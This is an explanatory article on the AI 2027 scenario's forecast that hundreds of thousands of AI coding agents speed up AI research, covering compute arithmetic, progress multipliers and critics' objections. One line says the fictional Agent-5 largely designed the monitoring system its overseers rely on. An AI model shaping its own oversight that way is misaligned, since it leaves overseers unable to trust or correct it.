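# AI 2027's forecast that hundreds of thousands of AI coders will speed up AI research

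## The scenario and the terms it uses

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, told as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online in April 2025. The story follows one leading AI company month by month as its AI systems take over the programming in its research, and then the rest of the research. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any of its engineers. By December 2027 it has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It gets there through a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research, and the research produces better AIs that speed it up further. Much of the argument about the forecast concerns how strong this loop would be, since a company that suddenly gains hundreds of thousands of AI programmers gains no extra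 computer chips to test their ideas on.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which got much right, including sweeping controls on chip exports and AIs that reason step by step in text. After leaving his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write the sequel. Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard, focused on forecasting when each kind of AI would arrive. Dean, then a Harvard student, worked out the computing power, and Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, drafted much of the story. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he takes no credit for the forecast itself.

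The authors wrote the story one period at a time, then threw out the first version and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They also published five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence), AI goals and security. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff supplements came late, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise the two supplements mainly explain the authors' reasoning, so their numbers are close to the story's but don't always match.

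### How sure the authors were of 2027

The year in the title was roughly the authors' most likely year for the arrival of the superhuman coder, the AI that starts the fast part of the loop. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were later because they left a lot of room for long delays. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, put Lifland's median at 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote that supplement but not the scenario, had a median of 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland's two models gave 2027 and 2028, but he moved his estimate later, partly because he thought the models might be missing something.

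When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches top human experts across cognitive work, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave these figures in January 2026, after several newspapers had reported 2027 as a confident prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began and moved later while they were writing. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the story's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

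A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Comments on AI 2027*, called the title "very odd" because, by the authors' own dates, events would prove the warning wrong just before anyone needed it. The reply was that each forecaster's most likely year, as distinct from those dates, was about 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword making the same distinction, and they have revised their dates several times since publication.

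Over the course of 2027, the AIs in the AI 2027 scenario go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors were unsure of both the date and the pace. They called this pace roughly their median guess, and thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

### OpenBrain and the four milestones

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. The company concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, and it names its successive models Agent-0 to Agent-5.

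AI 2027 divides AI research into two kinds of work. One is carrying out experiments, which includes writing the code, running it and monitoring the runs. The other is choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, a skill it calls research taste. It forecasts that AI will master the first kind earlier, and its first two milestones follow that order. Its reasons are that examples of code are plentiful and that a computer can check code more easily than a judgement about what to try next.

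A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but faster and in large numbers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, or compute. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The agents must also have varied enough expertise to be 30 times faster than other top coders with different skills.

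"30 times faster" means that a task takes a thirtieth of the time, excluding time spent waiting for experiments. The AI need not type or think 30 times as fast. The 5% is roughly the share of compute that AI 2027 forecast AI companies would spend on automated research by then. A copy is one running instance of the model, while an agent may use several copies at once, for example by having each attempt the same task and keeping the best result.

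A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all the cognitive work in AI research, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) by how far its skill exceeds that of the company's best researcher. This gap must be twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a SIAR's would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings). A SIAR must also keep the advantages in speed and numbers. The standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is similar but covers every cognitive task, and it compares the AI with the best and median professionals in each whole field rather than in one company.

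In the story, OpenBrain reaches these milestones in March, August, November and December 2027. The supplement assumes the March date, and its medians for the next two milestones are similar, at July and November 2027. Its median for the last, ASI, is April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 expresses how much the AI coders help as a single number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. This is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of compute, through better methods and data.

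Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same project. In the first, the company uses its AIs to speed up algorithmic work. In the second, it may not use any AI newer than 2024 for that purpose, though it may still run experiments on AIs or use them to generate training data. Neither version may add much compute. If the second version needs five weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The comparison uses the human staff that Kokotajlo and Lifland projected OpenBrain would have without automation. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier just by dismissing the researchers its AIs had replaced.

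The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code 30 times faster yields a multiplier well below 30. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If they would halve the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, once a year, then at a multiplier of 100 the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the faster research would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

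Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because it also depends on companies using more and more compute to train and run their models. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimates that each source has supplied about half of normal progress, and in its scenario AI does not speed up growth in the supply of chips. If AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by *m*, one half of progress runs at *m* times its usual speed and the other half is unchanged, so overall progress runs at (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which *AI 2027* rounds to about 5. Alexander gets exactly 5 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by holding compute constant, so that its half contributes nothing. A multiplier of 4 gives 2.5, though a footnote in the copy of *AI 2027* that Kokotajlo posted to LessWrong has "roughly 2x". Compute soon becomes the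 bottleneck for OpenBrain, and in June 2027 the company decides against new giant training runs and keeps training the model it already has.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The table lists the figures AI 2027 gives for each stage. A dash means the scenario gives no figure. The speeds compare the AIs' thinking with a human's.

| Date | System | Copies | Speed | Progress multiplier | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
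| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5x | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | – | – | 3x | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30x | 4x | SC |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10x | |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | – | – | 25x | SAR |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50x | about 50x | |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60x | – | |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | – | – | SIAR (ASI in December) |

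In October the story splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and the last two rows of the table follow the race ending. *AI 2027* gives no multiplier for Agent-5. The takeoff supplement gives multipliers of 250 for a SIAR and 2,000 for an ASI. It gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, while the story gives it 4, one of the small mismatches between the two.

AI 2027 equates the 200,000 copies in March with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is four copies per coder, although the footnotes in the AI Futures Project post mention about eight. In September, the copies think about 50 times faster than people, so they experience a year every week. OpenBrain also makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Thinking speed and the rate of algorithmic progress are separate quantities, though both are about 50 times the normal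 rate.

The increase in copies explains little of the acceleration. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two thirds, so the quantity of AI labour rises about 2.5 times, while the multiplier rises more than twelvefold. Most of the increase in the multiplier has to come from AIs that are better at research, so the forecast depends on that improvement at least as much as on the number of copies.

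People have less of the work to do as the AIs improve. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it fails at even simple tasks that take many steps. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, which people provide. A later version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 then triples it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Every researcher at the company effectively becomes the manager of a team of AIs.

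Agent-3 takes over the coding in March 2027. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 lacks some of the skills needed to manage the AI teams, mainly research taste. Research taste is hard to train because the results of research decisions take a long time to arrive and there is less data to learn from. OpenBrain therefore uses its new coders to build training environments that teach such skills. In one environment, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips and a research problem to solve together.

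By June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully, and some do harm by micromanaging their AIs. OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. The best human researchers still contribute taste and planning, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often report that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. AI 2027 estimates that research would slow by 50% if OpenBrain removed the humans. Taken literally, that estimate implies that about half of the tenfold speed in June still depends on people.

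That dependence is gone by September. A single copy of Agent-4, even running at human speed, is better at AI research than any person. The company's researchers can barely follow the work, and AI 2027 compares them to a board of directors. It describes no research that people still do in November, when OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work. A committee of company and government representatives decides how much autonomy to grant Agent-5, relying on a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed.

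## The authors' case for the number of copies and the speedup

The forecast estimates how many copies the leading company can run and how much they speed up its research. The number of copies comes mostly from arithmetic about chips, while the speedup depends on the authors' judgement and four small surveys. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

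### From the world's chips to one company's AI researchers

The count starts with the global supply of AI chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world had the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 and would have that of 100 million by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 2.25x a year, the product of 1.35x from better chips and 1.65x from making more of them. Dean expected high-speed memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor to limit production.

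The leading company's share of this supply also grows, from 5–10% in early 2025 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. In the first quarter of 2027, the company has about 7 million H100-equivalents on average and uses 6% of them, or roughly 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean estimated that this share was 1% in 2024. It stops at 6% because a company that used more of its compute this way would have too little left to test the researchers' ideas. The share used for experiments rises much more, from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Dean called the forecast of chip supply "uncertain but informed" and these internal shares only a best guess.

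### More copies or faster copies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. It also has to read the copy's working memory, which stores what that copy has processed so far. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own working memory. Adding copies therefore gets more work out of each reading, while making every copy slower. What usually limits the speed is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second. For a group of chips that holds one set of weights:

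tokens per second for each copy = bandwidth of the group ÷ (size of the weights + number of copies × working memory per copy)

For this calculation, Dean assumed a chip that did not yet exist, which the leading company would design to run AIs. Each chip reads 720 terabytes (TB) a second, 200 times as much as an H100, and 4,000 chips supply the 400,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the model's size, Dean multiplied an estimate of 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o by the square root of a thousandfold increase in training compute, which gives about 6 trillion, and rounded up to 10 trillion. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB, and each copy needs about 25 gigabytes (GB) of working memory.

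Dean worked out two extremes for every 1,000 chips. If each chip holds its own set of weights and serves 440 copies, the company gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share one set of weights and serve ten copies, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. *AI 2027* puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens, so the copies think roughly 3 times as fast as a person in the first case and 100 times as fast in the second.

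For the first quarter of 2027, Dean chose a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The supplement does not give the grouping of chips behind this choice, but groups of four chips serving 300 copies each would match the published figures. Each group would read 2,880 TB a second, and its copies' working memory would come to 7.5 TB. Each copy would then produce 2,880 / (5 + 7.5) = 230 tokens a second, which is about 17 times human thinking speed and which Dean rounded to 20 times. The 4,000 chips would make 1,000 groups, serving 300,000 copies in all.

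The result is sensitive to the figure of 25 GB per copy. The dimensions in the supplement's main text (20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and a width of 50,000) give 250 GB. A footnote reduces this by a factor of 0.1 for grouped-query attention, a technique that shrinks the working memory by letting parts of the model share stored data. Without this technique, 300 copies would need 75 TB, slightly more than four chips can hold, and the formula would give only 36 tokens a second. The same would happen if the technique worked but each copy kept 200,000 tokens in memory, which is plausible for an agent on a long project. The special chip matters less, because ordinary H100s with the same processing power would have half the bandwidth and run the copies at about half the speed.

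### From copies to coders

The documents give different numbers of copies. For March 2027, *AI 2027* has 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed, while Dean has 300,000 at about 17 times. The same hardware could produce either result, depending on how it is set up. If each group of ten chips serves 500 copies, the formula gives 7,200 / (5 + 12.5), or about 410 tokens a second for each of 200,000 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland give nearly the same speed, about 400.

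The figures for the end of 2027 are harder to reconcile. Dean's tables list 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed. The supplement's summary lists a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would produce more than twice as much text. The race ending of AI 2027 has 400,000 copies in November.

The number of coders is also uncertain. The 200,000 copies make 50,000 coders if each coder takes four copies, but only 25,000 if each takes eight, as in the story's footnote. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe 50,000 as about 30 times the number of human researchers they project for OpenBrain, which implies about 1,700 researchers. With 25,000 coders, the company would have only half the agents that the definition of a superhuman coder requires.

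### Why 50,000 superhuman coders give a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the new workforce makes the coding in a research project about 100 times faster. Each agent is 30 times faster by definition, there are many more of them, and all are as good as the best human coder. The rest of the research cycle, from running experiments to deciding what to try next, hardly speeds up. Once coding takes almost no time, abundant coders help mainly by getting more out of the company's limited compute. The authors estimate four such gains and one loss:

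| Effect | Factor |
|---|---|
| Focusing compute on the best project | 1.5–3x |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2x |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2–2x |
| Designing richer experiments | 1.1–1.5x |
| Losing diversity among coders | 0.8–1x |

The largest gain comes from changing how companies divide their chips. Today a company splits them among several teams, because a single team would leave many of them idle while it wrote code. The authors give the example of a top team with 20% of the compute. Giving that team all of the compute might make it only 1.5 times faster today. With superhuman coders, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished, so having all of the compute could make it about five times faster.

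Smaller experiments help because any saving in compute now speeds up the research directly. The company can also shift towards work that needs few chips, such as building more elaborate software around its models. Waste falls because the AIs check each experiment for bugs beforehand, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching. Richer experiments test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. The loss arises because the coders are all copies of one model and may share blind spots that a human colleague would notice.

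The middle values of these ranges multiply to 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x if the five errors are independent. The product would be 1.9x if all five factors were at the bottom of their ranges, and 18x if all were at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5x and called it just a guess. They had left out any help the coders give with choosing experiments, which would raise the number. But the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the next milestone, which is a reason for a lower number.

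### Why superhuman researchers give a multiplier of 25

That implausible answer was 417x, with a 90% interval from 130x to 1,900x. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the superhuman coder's 5x and multiplied it by seven more factors, including up to 8x for better research taste from having more researchers and up to 5x from having better researchers. They rejected the result because it "feels too high" and turned to two methods that use more survey data.

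The first of these imagines that digital copies replace all of OpenBrain's researchers and finish every task 30 times faster. The company has no more chips than before, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. To estimate how much that hurts, the authors ran two informal polls:

- On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that a tenth of their compute would cut their speed to 0.6 of normal.
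- On Twitter, 185 people answered the opposite question, how much ten times more compute would help. The median was between 1.2x and 2x, towards the high end. The Slack group's median for that question was 1.18x.

The Slack group's work seemed to need less compute than the Twitter group's, and probably much less than work at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered their figure for a tenfold compute cut from 0.6 of normal speed to 0.4. They then extended it to a thirtyfold cut and got 22% of normal speed, which reduces the 30x to about 7x. Their stated formula, 0.4 raised to the power log₁₀ 30, gives 26%, or nearly 8x. This discrepancy matters less than the change from 0.6 to 0.4, because 0.6 would have given 14x.

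Next they add 30 times as many researchers. They estimate that this multiplies progress by only 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. The extra researchers can put more thought into each experiment and pursue theory and other work that needs few chips, but they still compete for the same compute. If returns fall off smoothly at this rate, halving the number of copies would lower the multiplier by only about a fifth. The disagreements over the number of copies therefore affect the forecast much less than their size suggests.

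A third factor is talent, since every AI is now as good as the company's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster a company would make progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the authors' own guess was 4 times. Because a real company already has some top researchers, the authors used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, to count half of the gain on a multiplicative scale.

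Finally, the authors multiply the result by about 0.5 to account for a loss of diversity, with a range from 0.25 (0.28 in the supplement's text) to 0.95. They call this a wild guess. The product is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

The other method uses a March 2024 survey in which the researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar situation, where each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast and compute kept growing at its usual rate. Their estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from about 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it to algorithmic progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for talent, and got about 24x. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and chose 25x.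 Both results include the talent factor from the eight friends, so an error in it would shift both in the same direction. Without it, both come to about 10x.

The five employees also estimated separate gains, such as those from debugging experiments beforehand or running smaller ones. The product of these gains averaged about 14x, nearly three times their direct answers. This suggests that people overestimate the total when they multiply separate estimates, perhaps because the gains overlap. The superhuman coder's 5x is based on this kind of breakdown. If it is too high by the same proportion, the 5.8x falls to about 2x.

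### Beyond the best human researchers

The multipliers for the last two milestones come from extending the talent survey past the human range. Considering research taste alone, the eight friends gave a median estimate of 3.25x for the gap between a company of the best researchers and one of median researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, or about 10x, which raises the multiplier from 25x to 250x. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate another 1.25 of these 10x jumps. That would raise the multiplier by a further factor of about 18, but they expect diminishing returns and use 8, which gives 2,000x.

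This assumes that research taste can improve far beyond the best people, which no survey of human researchers can test directly. The authors think the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the top humans. They see no sign of gains levelling off among the best researchers, and no reason to think humans are near the limits of intelligence.

### How a century of research becomes a year

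To get dates from the multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland also need an estimate of how long people would take without AI help. For that estimate, they imagine a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

| Step | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
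| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

The first row combines several possibilities. The authors give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already as good at the rest of AI research, in which case the step takes no time. They give a 25% chance that it needs only new training environments, which would take people about two years. In the remaining 60% of cases, the missing skills need much more training compute or a scientific advance, and the step takes about five years. As a precedent for such an advance, they cite the progress from AlphaGo, an AI that learned to play Go, to EfficientZero, which learned games from far less data. They count roughly ten years between the two.

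The 19 years in the second row come from a rule of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AIs by the same proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes 10 years of research to automate the median OpenBrain researcher and 5 more to match the best, which increases total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years rather than 5, the same rule would give 60 years for the next step. The 95 years come from applying the rule to about one and a half further jumps.

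AI help shortens these times, and the speedup grows during each step. In *AI 2027*'s example, the first step would take about 3.5 years of human work, after allowing for the chance that it takes no time. The multiplier rises exponentially from 5x to 25x as the gap closes, for an effective speedup of about 10x over the whole step, so the work takes about four months. The same calculation turns 19 years into three and a half months, and 95 years into two months. If the superhuman coder's multiplier were 2x rather than 5x, the first step would take nearly eight months.

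The three calendar medians add up to about nine months. The authors' simulation gives a median of about 13 months for the whole takeoff, because a few very long delays push the median later. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower pace, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step (four forecasters) and one year for the second (three).

The simulation draws different human-only times on each run but keeps the multipliers fixed at 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the fixed multipliers among its limitations, along with leaving out growth in compute for training and experiments. The published date ranges therefore do not include the authors' uncertainty about the speedup, which ran from 8x to 139x for the superhuman AI researcher.

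## The objections and the replies to them

### Whether copies add up like people

Critics have mostly accepted the number of copies, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has reached similar numbers by other methods. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on tasks its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch assumed 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, and divided that output by the tokens needed for one person's daily work. AI 2027's 200,000 copies, running at 30 times human speed on about 400,000 H100-equivalents, would do as much thinking as 6 million people.

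A later Epoch report, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises, found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. In Dean's forecast, about 1% of the world's compute runs the leading company's AI researchers at the end of 2027. That share would support roughly 300,000 to 2 million agents. Dean's figures are 600,000 and a million copies.

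It is harder to estimate how much research so many copies would get done. In AI 2027's scenario, 300,000 copies are running in October 2027, each thinking 60 times faster than a person. If all their work counted in full, they would do 1.5 million person-years of research that month, which would take a team of 100 people 15,000 years. But many copies would try the same ideas, and some steps have to wait for others. The copies outnumber the team 3,000 to one. If those numbers made research only 50 times faster, before counting the copies' thinking speed, the month would be worth 250 years of the team's work. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's discount, in which 30 times as many researchers triple the pace of progress, it would be worth about 65 years. In each case, the company would still have only one month's use of its chips.

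In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a smooth discount like this still overstates how much extra researchers would speed up progress. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch, thinks today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. AI research has similar limits, since the steps within a training run must happen in order and a million researchers must avoid repeating one another's work.

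The outcome then depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining work improve. If they improve as fast as research effort grows, the feedback loop runs as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, the loop accelerates more gradually. If they improve even more slowly, automation could make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

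Trammell also gives reasons why AIs may work together better than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But their similarity is a weakness for now, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Trammell concludes that the limit might not delay an intelligence explosion at all, and that hardly anyone has studied this limit. Researchers could test it by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how quickly each group progresses.

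This objection weakens AI 2027's forecast less than readers might expect from its headline number of AI coders. The forecast's later multipliers come mainly from better researchers, not more copies, and Trammell treats better researchers as a separate source of progress. The limit on what more copies can add matters most for the first jump, from about 1,700 human researchers to 50,000 AI coders.

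### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a job that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. If a share *f* of the work gets no faster and the rest gets *s* times faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

If 1% of the work isn't sped up, the overall speedup can never exceed 100x. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman applied this limit to the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). AI research includes many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Newman imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with just ten of them, at least 1% of the work would stay slow, and speedups of 250x or 2,000x would be impossible.

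Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman replied that the argument holds when progress is the product of two factors, but that research has many parts and a company can't compensate for every slow one.

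Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Newman had misread the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job 30 times faster than the best people, so no important part of it stays at human speed. If 1% of the work went only 30 times faster and the rest took no time, the ceiling would be 3,000x, rather than the 100x that would apply if that 1% stayed at human speed. By the same arithmetic, a multiplier of 250 is possible if no more than 12% of the work is limited to 30x, but for a multiplier of 2,000 that share can be no more than 1.5%. Greenblatt added that the AIs would be running at about 100 times human speed when the multiplier reached 1,000. Any limit would therefore have to come from something other than thinking, such as compute.

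In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, not someone who can do everything that goes into a better model. But the broader definition makes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone harder to reach. Newman thought 1.5 to 10 years of human work was too little for the step from the superhuman coder (SC) to the SAR. If that step needed 20 years of human work, it would take two years at the forecast's effective speedup of about 10x, rather than four months.

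Amdahl's law still applies to the superhuman coder, which by definition only has to be good at engineering. Greenblatt accepted this but doubted that it would change the result much. Judging by the arithmetic, it could. If faster coding only saved time, coding would have to take up 81% of the research cycle for a 100-fold speedup in coding to yield a multiplier of 5. If coding took up half, the multiplier would be just under 2. The forecast's 5 therefore depends on guesses about how much compute the coders would save.

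Newman also cited Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Greenblatt answered that unforeseen difficulties would slow people as well as AIs, so they would lengthen the human-only times without lowering the multipliers. Lifland's own median date for AGI, by contrast, had moved almost 30 years earlier in three years, from about 2060.

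### Messy research

Newman's remaining doubts were about messy tasks, where answers are hard to check, and about whether such speedups are possible with little growth in compute, human data and experts. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, made a fuller argument about messy tasks in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). Lambert thinks much AI progress comes from better data, which researchers find by looking through examples, building intuitions and sometimes committing a large training run to a hunch. While working on a model called Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. Lambert calls this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by optimising a score.

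One objection is that AIs will be good at using rapid trial and error to improve results on narrow measures. This makes models a bit better, but it did not lead researchers to attempt GPT-3 or the first reasoning models.

Lifland's reply to Newman applies here too. Coding projects that take people months are also vague, and their intermediate steps are hard to check. An AI that had mastered them would have learned much of the judgement that other research needs. Newman concluded from this that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general intelligence, and so should take longer to build. Lifland's argument therefore makes the takeoff more plausible but also gives a reason to expect it later. Lifland also conceded that the supplement had not properly justified its last step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything. The authors expect skill at long projects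 to carry over to other fields, and expect AIs that learn efficiently to pick up the rest.

An Epoch AI test from November 2026 gives Lambert's side some support. Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*.

Lambert also doubted that companies would give AI researchers much compute, because the companies have so little to spare. He expected the share used for research to fall relative to the share used for serving customers. Dean instead forecasts that the share used for experiments will rise steeply.

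### Whether experiments need more chips

Compute for experiments is the limit that even Greenblatt considers important. The disagreement is over how far more or better thinking can replace it. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, and with today's levels of compute, labour and progress all set to 1:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

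The number ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute limits the pace of progress. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives this ceiling and the pace when labour is 900 times greater, as it would be with 30 times as many researchers working 30 times faster.

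| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 900x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30x | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x | 2x |

Epoch researchers used a value of about −0.4, from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a speedup from software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and tries to answer it. Economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between about 2x and 100x. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research:

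- Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AIs might do this in days or weeks.
- The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
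- More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.
- AI research has several possible routes to progress, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10x implausible, and one below 30x somewhat implausible, given everything that unlimited researchers could do to improve experiments. This is its most direct argument but the least independent of AI 2027. It rests on conversations with AI researchers and on the same kind of reasoning as the takeoff supplement, which Forethought cites. Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

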